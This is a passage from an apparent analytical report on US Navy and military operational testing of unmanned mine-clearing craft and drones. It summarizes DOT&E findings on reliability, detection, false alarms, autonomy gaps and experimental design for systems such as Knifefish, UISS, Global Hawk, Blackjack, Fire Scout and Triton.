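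In early 2014 DOT&E refused to approve an operational assessment because it "would have been a wasted effort." The Navy proposed to test a version of the vehicle that it did not plan to deploy, the test could not have covered key phases of a mission, and holding it would have delayed the upgrades. DOT&E also criticized the requirements. The required search rate had no limit on false alarms and did not count the time that crews need for planning, travel to the search area and recovery from failures. The system could therefore have met every key requirement without being able to do its job, which means the program had chosen the wrong response variable.

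The vehicle's hardest test was a technical evaluation, the Navy's final check before operational testing, aboard USS *Independence* from April to August 2015. The table shows the results for the vehicle alone, along with those from two earlier tests of the same version. An 80 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 80 percent of the time.

| Test | Operating hours | Failures | Hours between failures (80% interval) |
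|---|---|---|---|
| From the ship, September–October 2014 | 139.0 | 3 | 46.3 (20.8–126.1) |
| From shore, January–March 2015 | 163.4 | 7 | 23.3 (13.9–42.0) |
| Technical evaluation, April–August 2015 | 265.7 | 15 | 17.7 (12.5–25.8) |
| All three | 568.1 | 25 | 22.7 (17.4–30.1) |

The intervals overlap, so the apparent decline from one test to the next may be chance. Only the first interval reaches 75 hours, and it is based on three failures. Even the upper limit for the combined data is less than half the requirement. DOT&E found no statistical evidence that reliability had improved since 2010, and the Navy's figure of 39 hours was lower than the 44.4 hours it had started from. The whole system, including the sonar and other parts, averaged 18.3 hours. Defense News' *Official* (2015) reported that Gilmore, DOT&E's director, had put the figure at 18.8 hours in a memo that August.

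At sea, the failures left little time to hunt for mines. During the technical evaluation, the ship and four vehicles averaged five hours of hunting a week, less than a tenth of the planned pace. The crew launched vehicles 24 times and recovered them 18 times. After the other six launches, support craft had to tow the vehicle to port. Shore-based mechanics spent more than 4,000 hours on maintenance to support about 108 hours of minehunting. The Navy agreed that the vehicles failed too often but believed they could still accomplish their missions. DOT&E called that belief incorrect, and the pace of the trials supports DOT&E's view.

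In a single pass, the sonar also had not met its detection and classification requirements against deep-water mines moored near the bottom, mines moored close to the surface, or stealthy mines on the seabed. It also labeled too many harmless objects as mines. To reduce these false alarms, the Navy searched an area several times and discarded contacts that did not reappear. This reduced false alarms to an acceptable level under some conditions, but tests in late 2014 showed that it did not work in all the conditions that matter for operations. It also made searches slower than the Navy had predicted, because the predictions assumed one pass. In a 2012 assessment, operators had trouble identifying objects on the bottom in murky water.

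After an independent review, the Navy cancelled the program in early 2016. According to DOT&E, the Navy concluded that by relying on shore-based measurements, it had overestimated the vehicle's maturity and sent the system to sea too early. DOT&E had made a similar argument in 2013. It ultimately judged that the system would be neither operationally effective nor operationally suitable in combat. The Navy never completed an initial operational test of the system.

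### Knifefish

To replace the Remote Minehunting System, the Navy turned to an unmanned boat that would tow a sonar and to Knifefish, a free-swimming vehicle whose low-frequency sonar can detect mines on or buried in the seabed. Sean Stackley, then the Navy's acquisition chief, described Knifefish as the long-term solution if its endurance improved, according to Defense Daily's *Navy to Use Unmanned Boat, Knifefish UUV to Replace Troubled LCS Minehunting*. The Navy wanted Knifefish to take over detecting mines from trained dolphins and sea lions. After each mission, sailors download the sonar data, and machine-learning software helps them distinguish mines from other objects.

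#### The 2016 audit

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Navy Surface Mine Countermeasure Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (Knifefish)* (2016) traced much of the program's trouble to a lack of coordination between the Navy office that wrote the requirements for Knifefish and the one that wrote them for the ship. The vehicle's communications equipment was incompatible with the ship's, and the redesign made the vehicle three feet longer. The contractor had also assumed that the ship would stop to recover the vehicle, while Navy procedure was to keep moving at three knots or more. The changes to address these two problems cost about $2.3 million.

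Funding shortfalls delayed the program's milestones by 14 months, and the program office made up time by cutting developmental testing from 21 months to 9 and operational testing from 12 months to 9. The Inspector General warned that engineers might not have time to correct the problems the tests uncovered. The Navy's operational testers had at first planned to base their assessment on developmental results, but by the time of the audit they had added a separate event with military users.

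The most serious finding was that Knifefish had not demonstrated its key requirement, which was to detect, classify and identify bottom and buried mines in a single pass. This was still the case in March 2016, after almost five years of development, and the program's own staff rated its minehunting capability as high risk. The Inspector General recommended that the Navy either reconfirm Knifefish as the solution and fund it properly, or cancel it and put the remaining $751.5 million to better use. The Inspector General considered the Navy's comments only a partial response because they did not explain how the Navy would define the missing requirements or reassess the program, and asked for further comments by that December.

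#### The 2019 operational assessment

General Dynamics, which built Knifefish, held trials off Boston before the Navy's operational test. In Shephard Media's *Knifefish UUV completes contractor trials*, the company reported successes against buried, bottom and moored test targets. Shephard Media's *General Dynamics completes SAT of Knifefish UUV* reports that formal acceptance tests, held later off Boston, showed that the vehicle could find and identify mines in high clutter. The announcements give no detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot check these results.

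The operational assessment took place near the entrance to Boston harbor in May 2019. DOT&E describes 12 missions, six in each of two areas. The targets were stand-ins that the Navy's test agency had accredited as representing foreign mines that were moored, lying on the bottom or buried. Trained Navy operators ran the vehicles and analyzed the data. On the sixth and twelfth missions, they launched a second vehicle in a neighboring area without mines to check whether two vehicles would interfere with each other.

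DOT&E judged the testing adequate for its objectives and concluded that Knifefish needed further development before it could be effective and suitable. The vehicle exceeded its requirement for availability, the share of time it is ready for use. It missed its reliability requirement because hardware failures ended two sorties early and faults in the analysis equipment delayed the processing of sonar data.

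These verdicts do not establish how the system would perform elsewhere, which is the most important question for a machine-learning system. The developers had trained and tuned the classification software in areas and environments similar to those of the test, and with the same few mine variants. DOT&E said it therefore could not assess performance in new environments. The test provided no data on other mine variants or on whether the system could tell mines from mine-like objects and clutter. Because of test limitations, DOT&E could not fully assess how detection of buried mines changed with burial depth.

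An adequate test can leave such gaps because adequacy depends on the test's objectives. This early assessment could show whether sailors were able to operate the system and find mines with it under familiar conditions. Predicting performance in the Persian Gulf or the Baltic would have required testing under a wider range of conditions. The first two columns of the table summarize DOT&E's account, and the third gives one way to fill the gaps.

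| Factor | In the 2019 assessment | In a wider design |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Two areas similar to those used in development | Mud, sand and rock seabeds, including sites that developers had never used |
| Mine variant | A limited number, all used in development | Additional variants withheld from the developers |
| Clutter | No data on telling mines from other objects | Known rocks and debris, at low and high density |
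| Burial depth | Buried mines, but too little data to relate detection to depth | Several measured depths in each kind of sediment |

The first two factors matter most when their levels are "familiar" and "new", which gives four combinations: a familiar site with familiar mines, a familiar site with new mines, a new site with familiar mines, and a new site with new mines. The 2019 assessment covered only the first. If performance dropped only at new sites, the developers would need more seabed data, perhaps from the region where a ship was heading. If it dropped only for new mines, they would need recordings of more mines. Testing all four combinations would also reveal interactions, such as when a system handled either change alone but failed when both occurred.

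The radar networks that failed in unfamiliar scenes are a reason to expect trouble at new sites. Research trials of sonar recognition have also varied the seabed.

A test field needs clutter because a detection rate does not measure false alarms. Suppose a field contains 10 mines and 500 rocks, and two versions of the software each find 9 of the mines. If the first version mislabels 5 percent of the rocks as mines, the crew has 34 contacts to investigate, 25 of them harmless. If the second mislabels 20 percent, the crew has 109. On a field with mines and no rocks, the two versions would have the same score. Knifefish staff had told the Inspector General that identification errors could cause too many areas to be marked as dangerous and delay clearance. False alarms had also been one of the main faults of the Remote Minehunting System's sonar.

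Testers should bury mines at several depths because Knifefish was built in large part to find buried mines. A single detection rate for all buried mines would not show whether performance drops under thicker sediment. The effect of depth may also differ between sand and mud, so testers would have to use the same depths in both.

Testers cannot change the seabed between runs, which makes a full design expensive. They can move the ship to a few sites and rearrange the mines and clutter at each one between missions. Statisticians call this a split-plot design, and its weakness is that learning more about the seabed's effect requires more sites, not just more missions. More missions in the two Boston areas would have given a firmer estimate for those areas but no information about a third. Even a clear difference between the two would have been hard to explain, since areas differ in depth, sediment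 and clutter at the same time.

#### After the assessment

The Naval Sea Systems Command announced in *US Navy's Knifefish UUV Program Achieves Milestone C* (2019) that the Navy had approved low-rate production in August 2019. The approval came three months after the assessment and five months before DOT&E finished its classified report. The $44.6 million contract covered five systems of two vehicles each, according to Kumar's *GDMS delivers first LRIP Knifefish SMCM UUV system to USN*. The Navy planned to upgrade and test the vehicle in steps before an initial operational test.

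That test does not appear in DOT&E's later reports on the package. When the Navy tested the whole package in August 2022, it used an early "Block 0" Knifefish only to check that a crew could launch, recover and operate it alongside the other unmanned systems. Rear Adm. Casey Moton, who headed the Navy's unmanned programs, confirmed this in Navy Times' *US Navy declares its mine countermeasures suite ready for operations* (2023) and said that the Navy would pause purchases while it pursued improvements. In its fiscal 2023 report, DOT&E still listed an improved Block I version as a future part of the package. The fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* notes that the Navy had removed it but gives no reason. There is still no public answer on whether Knifefish can recognize mines on an unfamiliar seabed.

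### The Unmanned Influence Sweep System

An influence mine explodes when it senses a ship's magnetic field or the noise of its machinery. The Unmanned Influence Sweep System is an unmanned boat that tows a magnetic cable and a noise generator to trigger such mines. It doesn't need to recognize mines, so it has no classifier to confuse. Its effectiveness depends on the crew correctly predicting how far its signals will reach in a given stretch of water and how each type of mine will respond.

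Sailors operated the UISS boat from shore in a November 2019 operational assessment in southern Florida. The assessment showed that the boat could sweep magnetic and acoustic mines, but established little else. According to DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)*, from the office's fiscal 2020 report, the Navy's test agency had issued an incorrect test directive, so the mission planner programmed sweeps against mines whose characteristics differed from those in the approved plan. This made it impossible to compare the results with the Navy's requirements. Designed experiments are vulnerable to this kind of mistake because their results apply to the conditions that testers actually set, not those in the plan.

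Poor information also affected the planning. The planning software was incomplete, so the planner copied values such as the width of the swept path from paper references and entered them by hand. The database lacked the correct environmental data for the test area, and the planner used the wrong values for the area's acoustics. Analysts later found that the boat had not always cleared the planned share of mines, partly because the planning values from developmental testing were inaccurate. The noise generator also failed during the assessment, and nobody noticed until the assessment was over. The system had no sensor to alert the operator when the generator stopped making noise, and DOT&E recommended adding one.

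High seas shortened the available time, and the testers completed all the planned missions only by shrinking the test area. Range safety rules prohibited work at night. The boat started its runs already at the minefield, and the testers did not time how long a crew needed to recover, refuel and relaunch it. DOT&E therefore could not assess how much water the system could sweep in sustained operations. The boat also ran for too few hours to show whether it could meet its reliability requirement. The remote operator could not see well enough through its cameras and radar to routinely avoid other vessels without help from safety boats. The Navy used the preliminary results to support a January 2020 decision to begin low-rate production.

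The initial operational test, in 2021, had two main parts. In March, crews operated the boat from shore against mine surrogates in shallow water near Panama City, Florida. In May and June, they ran complete missions from a Littoral Combat Ship in shallow and deep minefields off southern California. That August, the Navy announced in NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy's Unmanned Influence Sweep System Completes Initial Operational Test and Evaluation* (2021) that it had completed the ship-based test. But DOT&E's fiscal 2021 *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* reported that the Navy had not conducted all the planned testing, had departed from the approved plans in places, and had run only about half of the shallow-water missions planned for California. It attributed the shortfall to maintenance problems and a lack of available targets.

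DOT&E also wrote a fuller version for officials and Congress, marked as controlled information. Breaking Defense (2022) reported its contents after the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published it. Maintainers lacked adequate repair instructions and needed outside experts, and these problems kept the Navy from collecting "substantial amounts of planned test data." The public version mentioned only maintenance issues. Public summaries of other programs may also mention a problem briefly without disclosing that it left large gaps in the data.

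DOT&E completed a classified report on the test in June 2022, and the Navy declared the system ready for initial use the next month. In the unclassified summary, published in the fiscal 2022 edition of *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)*, DOT&E found that the system was not operationally suitable. When operated from a Littoral Combat Ship, it was ready for use 29 percent of the time, which DOT&E said was well below the Navy's minimum. The summary does not give that minimum. DOT&E judged the incomplete test adequate for assessing effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Its only public finding on effectiveness was that the system had demonstrated its designed capability against "a limited set" of the surrogates. It recommended tests against mine threats that the Navy had left out.

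The Navy did not dispute the verdict but said it was out of date. Moton told Defense Daily that the program had looked into every problem from the 2021 test and changed the boats. In the August 2022 test of the whole package, he said, the Navy saw "a marked improvement" and no significant repeats of the earlier failures. He said most of the problems came from the design of the test boats, which Textron had built, and that Bollinger would build the fixes into the production boats from the start.

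The Navy's claim is plausible, since engineers had a year to work on known faults. But Moton gave no new availability figure, and DOT&E has not published one. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report still describes the system as not operationally suitable, citing the June 2022 evaluation. That evaluation came before the test in which the Navy says the fixes worked, so it does not refute the claim. A published availability figure from August 2022, with the number of operating hours and the rules for counting failures, could largely settle whether the fixes worked. Two figures for the Remote Minehunting System were far apart under different counting rules.

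### The AN/AQS-20C sonar and the full package

The AN/AQS-20C is an improved version of the sonar that the Remote Minehunting System towed. The Navy added new side-looking and forward-looking sonars, which it expected to reduce false alarms and locate contacts more accurately. An intermediate version, the AN/AQS-20B, did poorly in early tests, and the Navy dropped its plan to field it. In 2015 the program office expected the AN/AQS-20C to enter operational testing in fiscal 2018. It reached its initial operational test in August 2022, when sailors towed it behind the unmanned boat during the test of the whole package aboard USS *Cincinnati*, off southern California.

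According to Navy Times, that test included 230 hours of minehunting with the unmanned boat over 33 missions, and 12 helicopter sorties. The 230 hours may not be comparable with the 94 hours that the Remote Minehunting System managed in 58 days at sea, because DOT&E's 94 hours covered only the time spent actively searching for mines and examining contacts, and Navy Times did not explain how the Navy counted its 230. The fiscal 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* says that the testing followed approved plans and was sufficient to show that a crew could coordinate the package's systems. It gives no performance figures because analysis was still under way.

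In May 2023 the Navy declared that the sonar had reached initial operational capability, meaning that the fleet could start using it. Seapower's *Navy Declares Initial Operational Capability of Mine Countermeasures Mission Package* reports that Vice Adm. Scott Conn made the same declaration for the package. The sonar's operational test was not yet finished. According to DOT&E's *AN/AQS-20X*, the Navy still had to evaluate how well the boat and sonar would withstand a cyberattack, and DOT&E would report on effectiveness and suitability only after that. The Navy authorized full-rate production of the boat and sonar in the same fiscal year.

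The cyber evaluation planned for fiscal 2024 did not take place because the equipment was unavailable, and the funding expired at the end of that year. A Navy team did some cyber testing aboard USS *Canberra*, and DOT&E accepted the data but judged the testing too limited to support a conclusion. The fiscal 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* gives no separate conclusion about the sonar and no figures for its detection rate or false alarms, so the public cannot tell whether the upgrade fixed the faults that earlier tests found in the AN/AQS-20A.

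DOT&E has also been unable to judge the package as a whole, which it attributes to the two helicopter systems. The Navy put the laser detector and the mine-destroying device into service in fiscal 2016 without an initial operational test, although both had shown low reliability beforehand. The August 2022 test used them only to a limited extent. The Navy has since supplied data from their use in the fleet, which DOT&E considers insufficient. Fleet data can show that a system worked on a particular occasion, but crews who are training or deployed do not usually choose conditions to fill gaps in testing, and they may not know how many mines they missed.

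The Navy conducted no operational test of the package in fiscal 2025. In June 2025, however, the Secretary of the Navy certified, based on the Navy's own assessment, that ships with the package and the Navy's other remaining mine-clearing units together met the requirements of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. The certification allowed the Navy to retire its Avenger-class minesweepers and MH-53E helicopters in the Middle East, and the Navy is planning a separate certification for the Indo-Pacific. It is still working on the boat's communications range, endurance, operating depth and data analysis. DOT&E had also criticized the Remote Minehunting System for its short communications range.

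Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026) quotes defense analysts, along with retired Navy captains who had served on minesweepers. They consider the package less effective than the four Avengers it replaced in the region, and they blame technical limits and malfunctions. Their experience makes the criticism worth attention, but it is not a test result. DOT&E says it cannot determine whether the package is effective or suitable, and no published operational test settles the question.

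The planned tests seem unlikely to produce more data. The program office has told DOT&E that it does not intend to conduct the cyber evaluation or the performance test of the helicopter systems, though the package needs both to complete its initial operational test. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E asked the Navy either to submit an updated test plan for approval or to state formally that it intends to stop testing.

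## What did operational tests of unmanned aircraft find?

DOT&E has published much more about its tests of unmanned aircraft than about its tests of mine-clearing craft. Its *RQ-4B Global Hawk Block 30 Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2011) covers a large jet that photographs targets and intercepts signals from about 60,000 feet. Its *RQ-21A Blackjack Small Tactical Unmanned Aircraft System* (2015) covers a 135-pound aircraft that Marines launch with compressed air and catch on a hanging rope. Both reports give numerical results and mention designed experiments. For two Navy aircraft, the MQ-8C Fire Scout helicopter and the MQ-4C Triton, which is based on Global Hawk, DOT&E has published only short summaries of classified reports.

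| Aircraft and test | Flown | Designed experiment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk Block 30, initial operational test, October–December 2010 | 18 flights, 285 hours | Used to select images for rating, by sensor, range, target type and terrain | Not effective for near-continuous surveillance; not suitable |
| Blackjack, initial operational test, January–December 2014 | 38 flights, 234 hours | Used to test target classification, by distance and camera angle | Not effective; not suitable |
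| Fire Scout, initial operational test, April 2018–March 2019 | 35 flights, 192 hours | Not stated | Not effective; not suitable; not survivable against cyberattack |
| Triton, operational assessment, July 2018–May 2019 | 5 flights, 59 hours | Not stated | No public verdict on effectiveness or suitability |

DOT&E judged the first three tests adequate. These programs are not a representative sample, and some unmanned aircraft pass their operational tests. In 2021, for example, DOT&E found that Army units with the Shadow Block III, a smaller surveillance aircraft, were operationally effective.

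### Sensors at different ranges

Marines watching Blackjack's video need to tell a rifle from a shovel, because the difference may show whether a person is hostile. The Navy's test agency used a designed experiment to measure how often operators classified such objects correctly. It varied the slant range (the straight-line distance from aircraft to target) and the camera's downward angle. The requirement was a 50 percent success rate on objects one meter long, with the aircraft 3,000 feet up and the camera pointing down at 45 degrees, which gives a slant range of 4,242 feet (3,000 × √2).

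DOT&E used regression models to estimate the success rate at that distance. The ranges in brackets are 80 percent confidence intervals.

| Sensor, one-meter objects | Over desert | Over the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera | 41% (24–60) | 43% (24–64) |
| Infrared | 48% (34–63) | 11% (4–25) |

The move from desert to sea made almost no difference to the daylight camera but cut the infrared success rate by more than three-quarters, the kind of interaction that designed experiments can reveal. DOT&E suggests this happened because the infrared sensor could not focus automatically on the ocean, whose temperature is nearly uniform, unless whitecaps provided some contrast. The infrared sensor did meet its own requirement, which was to classify three-meter objects such as vehicles, and its operators classified all of those correctly.

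DOT&E concluded that the daylight camera had failed, but the evidence for this is weak. Both of the camera's intervals include 50 percent, so the data are consistent with a camera that just passes as well as one that falls far short. A simple count of successes in about a dozen attempts would give an interval roughly as wide. The test did not show that the camera met the requirement, which is reason enough to withhold a pass but not to conclude that the camera fell short.

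Distance had a clearer effect. At a slant range of 3,000 feet, operators classified more than 60 percent of objects correctly. In an earlier test in 2012, the requirement specified only the aircraft's altitude, and DOT&E judged the sensor promising. The Marine Corps then added the 45-degree angle, which increased the distance to the target by 1,242 feet. DOT&E attributes the worse result in 2014 to this change and to the addition of targets at sea. The daylight camera did about as well over water as over land, so its figures support only the first explanation.

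For Global Hawk, the test team used a designed experiment to choose 182 images for analysts to rate on a scale from 0 to 9. A rating of 2 means that an analyst could identify a large structure such as a hangar, and 6 means a specific type of aircraft. The requirement was a 5 at 80 kilometers for the daylight camera, 50 for infrared and 120 for radar. Unlike in the Blackjack test, the team chose from images that crews had taken on realistic missions. This kept the conditions realistic but limited the choice to combinations of conditions that occurred on those flights.

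Other analysts checked 1,138 images for the details a commander would want. DOT&E counted an image as having high intelligence value if the analysts could make out more than half of these details.

| Sensor | Distance to target | Average rating | Images of high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera | Up to 50 km | 6.3 | 87% |
| Daylight camera | 50–80 km | 5.2 | 49% |
| Infrared | Up to 30 km | 5.6 | 73% |
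| Infrared | 30–50 km | 4.7 | 47% |

At 50 to 80 kilometers, the daylight camera met the resolution requirement on average, but about half of its pictures lacked most of the details analysts were looking for. The radar's average rating stayed between 5.4 and 5.7 out to 170 kilometers, yet its images also became less useful with distance. Resolution alone was therefore an incomplete response variable, and measuring usefulness as well made the test more informative. The infrared sensor missed its requirement, a shortfall the Pentagon had accepted in 2008 after seeing developmental test results.

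DOT&E counted the requirement for Global Hawk's daylight camera as met, noting that the required rating at 80 kilometers fell within the confidence interval. It counted Blackjack's requirement as not met, although the required 50 percent also fell within the interval. The estimate for Global Hawk may have met the requirement, but the public report does not give it. A "met" or "not met" label does not show how close the result was, so it helps to check the interval too.

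### Reliability and data links

Global Hawk's cameras worked well enough, but the aircraft was too often unavailable to use them. The Air Force wanted three aircraft to provide useful coverage for 55 percent of a 30-day period. In a week of intensive flying, they provided it for 39 percent of the time. The Air Force lacked the resources to fly for the full 30 days, so its testers used the reliability data in a simulation, which estimated 27 percent for that period. At a peacetime pace of up to three flights a week, the aircraft provided 42 percent of the coverage that commanders had requested. Critical parts failed often, which canceled takeoffs, cut flights short and used up the spares.

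The payload that intercepts signals was also unreliable. It was fully working for only 48 percent of mission time, and crews had to reset it often. The expected intelligence report resulted from 40 of 152 test scenarios involving radar signals and 6 of 75 involving communications signals. DOT&E blamed both the equipment and incomplete training, since most operators had never carried out a realistic mission from start to finish with this sensor.

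Maj. Gen. David Eichorn, who headed the Air Force's test center, reached a milder conclusion on effectiveness. He called the system "effective with significant limitations" but found it unsuitable (Military Periscope, 2011). DOT&E's verdict differs less than it appears to, because it applied to near-continuous surveillance, and DOT&E acknowledged that the aircraft was useful at a slower pace. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, told FlightGlobal that deployed aircraft were performing at better than 90 percent "mission effectiveness". Without a definition of that term, the figure cannot be compared with DOT&E's.

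After the test, the Air Force revised its requirements for spare parts and began a program to improve reliability, according to DOT&E. DOT&E reported that the Air Force had corrected most of the reliability and availability problems by 2017. It also reported that a Pentagon decision to retire the fleet, later reversed, had disrupted the program, and that nobody had run a comprehensive test to confirm that all the major faults were gone. A later version, Block 40, has a different radar, and DOT&E found that crews lost 23 percent of their collection time to faults in that radar during early operational testing. After the formal test ended in January 2016, DOT&E judged the aircraft suitable for operations that were not continuous.

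Blackjack had similar trouble staying over its target. It covered 83.8 of the 122.7 hours that ground commanders requested, or 68 percent. Of 45 attempted flights, 19 launched on time, did their assigned work and stayed for the whole period. It averaged 15.2 flight hours between failures that stopped or prevented a mission, against a requirement of 50.

That average leaves out the worst site, Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, where the crew worked in the open and had 5 such failures in 20.9 hours. At Twentynine Palms, in the California desert, they worked from a permanent hangar and had 12 in 188.3 hours. DOT&E excluded Camp Lejeune after finding that the failure rates differed significantly. Including all three sites would make the average 12.3 hours. The separate figures are more useful than either average because the Marines intend to use Blackjack from rough sites. But the sites differed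 in several ways, so the test cannot show that the hangar made the difference.

The loss of an aircraft on the first flight also complicated the results. A Blackjack system has five aircraft and counts as available if at least two can fly and the ground equipment works. After the crash, the Marines had four aircraft, and the system was available 66.9 percent of the time, short of the required 80. DOT&E estimated the effect of the loss by bootstrapping, or drawing thousands of random samples from the recorded periods of working and broken equipment. With four aircraft, 39.6 percent of the samples reached 80 percent availability. With a simulated fifth aircraft, 61 percent did. The system might therefore have met the requirement if it had kept all five aircraft, but it would not have done so with statistical confidence.

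Fire Scout, a helicopter that flies from Littoral Combat Ships, received the worst ratings of the three. DOT&E reported in 2019 that both it and the Navy considered the aircraft not operationally effective, not operationally suitable and not cyber survivable, meaning not able to keep working through a cyberattack. The main causes were the aircraft's poor reliability, the poor image quality and performance of its camera system, and an unreliable data link, which carries the camera's video to the ship and the crew's commands to the camera. Heavy operator workload and an immature supply system added to the suitability problems.

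The test took place at an airfield in Maryland and aboard USS *Coronado* off California. The Navy's test agency designed the events to test whether crews could detect, classify and identify targets over land and at sea. DOT&E's summary identifies the equipment that performed badly, but it gives no detection rates and does not break the results down by target, range or sea state. It reports that Fire Scout flew through cloud and light rain without trouble and had much better endurance than the older model.

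The Navy declared the helicopter ready for initial use in June 2019, three months before DOT&E sent its full report to Congress. In response to the findings, the Navy formed a "Tiger Team" that included fleet members to work on the data link, the camera and cybersecurity. According to Aviation Week's *DOD Deems MQ-8C Not Operationally Effective, Suitable*, the Navy said its fiscal 2021 budget request was not directly tied to the problems found in testing, but that it planned fixes before the first deployment. DOT&E asked for another operational test to verify the fixes.

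### What the aircraft did on their own

Little of this evidence concerns autonomy. Blackjack's 41 percent classification rate measures how well people classified what they saw on video, and analysts rated Global Hawk's pictures. Neither result measures the performance of automatic target recognition software like the networks tested on radar images. The nearest equivalent is Global Hawk's signals payload, which identifies radars automatically. It detected 62 percent of the radar signals in the test and correctly identified 79 percent of those, or about 49 percent of all the signals. It detected at least 70 percent of signals for 15 of the 32 combinations of radar type and operating mode. Details of which radars it missed are in a classified annex.

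Autonomy in flight mostly means following a plan that people wrote beforehand. Planners load Global Hawk's computers with a route and emergency instructions, including where to go if the aircraft loses contact with its pilot. In the test, programming a realistic mission took 46 hours and preparing the pilot's book of instructions took another 58. Checking the plan in a flight simulation then took four weeks. Planners can reuse checked routes, which is enough for most regular missions over a familiar area.

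DOT&E's most important finding about Global Hawk's autonomy is that, in some situations, the aircraft may not be able to carry out its emergency instructions if its data link fails while it is off its planned route. Crews cannot send it a new plan after takeoff, so a pilot who wants to look at an unexpected target has to steer it there manually. If the link fails during the detour, the aircraft tries to follow the emergency instructions for its original route. DOT&E describes this as a risk but does not report how many trials, if any, cut the link away from the route. It recommended that the Air Force make it possible to send new plans in flight.

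A scenario search could examine this risk in simulation by varying where the aircraft is and when the link fails. A designed experiment could then compare link failures on and off the planned route, at several distances from base and in different winds. The simulation that planners already use to check each route might be a starting point, but it would need to represent the emergency behavior accurately.

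Blackjack's crash also involved automatic functions. The mission computer reset itself during launch, and the aircraft was destroyed when the crew tried to recover it. DOT&E found that the operators' manual lacked important information about the computer's logic, so crews did not know which conditions switched various functions on or off, and this contributed to the loss. A better manual would help the crew, but testers would also need to trigger resets at different points in a flight to learn how the software behaves.

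Blackjack's software could fly only circular orbits automatically. In 28 of 32 missions, ground units wanted the aircraft to circle to one side of the target, where people below were less likely to see or hear it. From there, the aircraft's body blocked the camera for 5 to 30 seconds at a time, and operators lost track of important targets. An orbit shaped like a bow tie would have kept the target in view. One experienced operator flew this shape by repeatedly moving the circle by hand, but could do nothing else at the same time.

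One finding in Fire Scout's summary bears on autonomy. The crew's control of the helicopter was reliable, and it never had to make a lost-link recovery. The test therefore provided no evidence about how the helicopter behaves when the control link fails.

The main question for Triton has been whether it can avoid other aircraft. In an operational assessment that ended in January 2016, its sensors detected and classified ships at greater distances than required, but it could not keep a safe separation from other aircraft on its own. DOT&E warned that any such limitation would reduce Triton's effectiveness. The Navy had stopped developing the radar meant for this purpose. By 2019 the Navy had another way to comply with the rules for flying near other traffic, which DOT&E said would ease the restrictions on Triton's first deployment without removing them. Researchers have used scenario searches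 to examine collision-avoidance logic, but neither of DOT&E's summaries mentions such a search for Triton.

The recommendations in the two full reports give a rough measure of how much attention autonomy received. Of the 16 in the Global Hawk summary, four concern flight plans, avoiding other aircraft or collecting intelligence without a data link. Of the 11 in Blackjack's summary, two concern automatic functions (more orbit shapes and a better description of the system in the manual). Most of the rest deal with sensors, communications, spare parts, training and repairs. That emphasis is reasonable for aircraft that broke down so often, but good results in those areas would not show that the software makes sound decisions.

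### Tests that ended early or never began

Triton's 2016 assessment went well enough to support low-rate production. It covered about 60 flight hours, and Aerospace Testing International's *Northrop Grumman UAS completes operational assessment* reports that the contractor and Navy checked the sensors at different altitudes and ranges. The full results are classified, so the public cannot see how performance changed with altitude or range.

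The next assessment was supposed to have nine flights totaling 192 hours over three weeks. The Navy flew five, totaling 58.6 hours, between July 2018 and May 2019. DOT&E attributed the shortfall to poor reliability, an immature system and bad weather. In September 2018, the Navy also lost an aircraft that landed with its wheels up. Problems with reliability, documentation, training and the controls contributed to the accident. The assessment still showed that the sensors performed as they had in 2016, and the Navy went ahead with plans to send two aircraft to Guam.

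Triton has still not begun its initial operational test. The Navy planned it for summer 2017, then summer 2020, then January 2023. DOT&E refused to approve the 2023 plan because faults in the signals-intelligence equipment made a realistic test impossible. The Navy nevertheless declared the aircraft ready for initial use that July. Three flights in spring 2024 confirmed that the faults still prevented realistic testing, according to the fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton*.

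The fiscal 2025 edition of DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton* describes three more signals flights in December 2024 and further testing during large exercises in 2025, but the problems remained. By then the Navy had fielded five newer configurations of the aircraft without any operational testing of their effectiveness or suitability. DOT&E says the aircraft's effectiveness in its main signals-intelligence missions is unknown, and the Navy has not yet shown that it can reliably retrieve the signals data that Triton collects. Until it can, evaluators will have trouble measuring performance under any conditions, even with a well-designed test.

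The Navy also cut short its testing of a Fire Scout upgrade that added a radar for finding ships. Most of the tests took place from land, over the Chesapeake Bay, between April 2021 and August 2023. The Navy did limited flying from a ship, but no dedicated operational test aboard one at sea. In March 2024 the Navy's test agency stopped before completing the approved plan because it believed it had enough data, but DOT&E disagreed. The fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *MQ-8C Fire Scout* reports that the upgraded aircraft was neither effective nor suitable, but that some aspects of its effectiveness and suitability could not be determined from the data.

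DOT&E did not ask for more testing, because the Navy planned to finish retiring the helicopter in fiscal 2026. The evaluation included no cyber test, and DOT&E carried over its 2019 finding that the basic aircraft could not survive a cyberattack. A software update had probably improved reliability, but the public summary does not quantify the improvement. No published test shows whether the Tiger Team fixed the problems it was set up to address.

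The MQ-25 Stingray, an unmanned tanker that will refuel other aircraft from carriers, is at a much earlier stage. In 2022, after production delays, the Navy decided to base its production decision on flights that a Boeing-owned prototype had made between June 2019 and December 2021. DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)*, from the fiscal 2025 report, explains why the office considered this evidence inadequate. The prototype's structure, fuel system and communications differed from those of the planned aircraft. Boeing controlled it from its own ground station instead of the one the Navy will use. DOT&E had not observed the flights, and the Navy had not originally intended them as an operational assessment.

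The production decision then slipped, and the Navy received its first MQ-25 test aircraft in May 2025. DOT&E approved a new test master plan in November 2025 but had not approved any individual operational test plan. It had too little data to judge effectiveness, suitability or survivability. DOT&E wants the Navy to run an operational assessment with non-prototype aircraft and continue it through the first period of test flights from a carrier.

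## What did scenario search find in a simulated undersea vehicle?

The published tests of unmanned aircraft contain little evidence about how software makes decisions on its own. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a scenario search, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), to study such decisions in undersea vehicles. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center funded it. The fullest account is the dissertation by Mullins, who led the work on the tool's algorithms.

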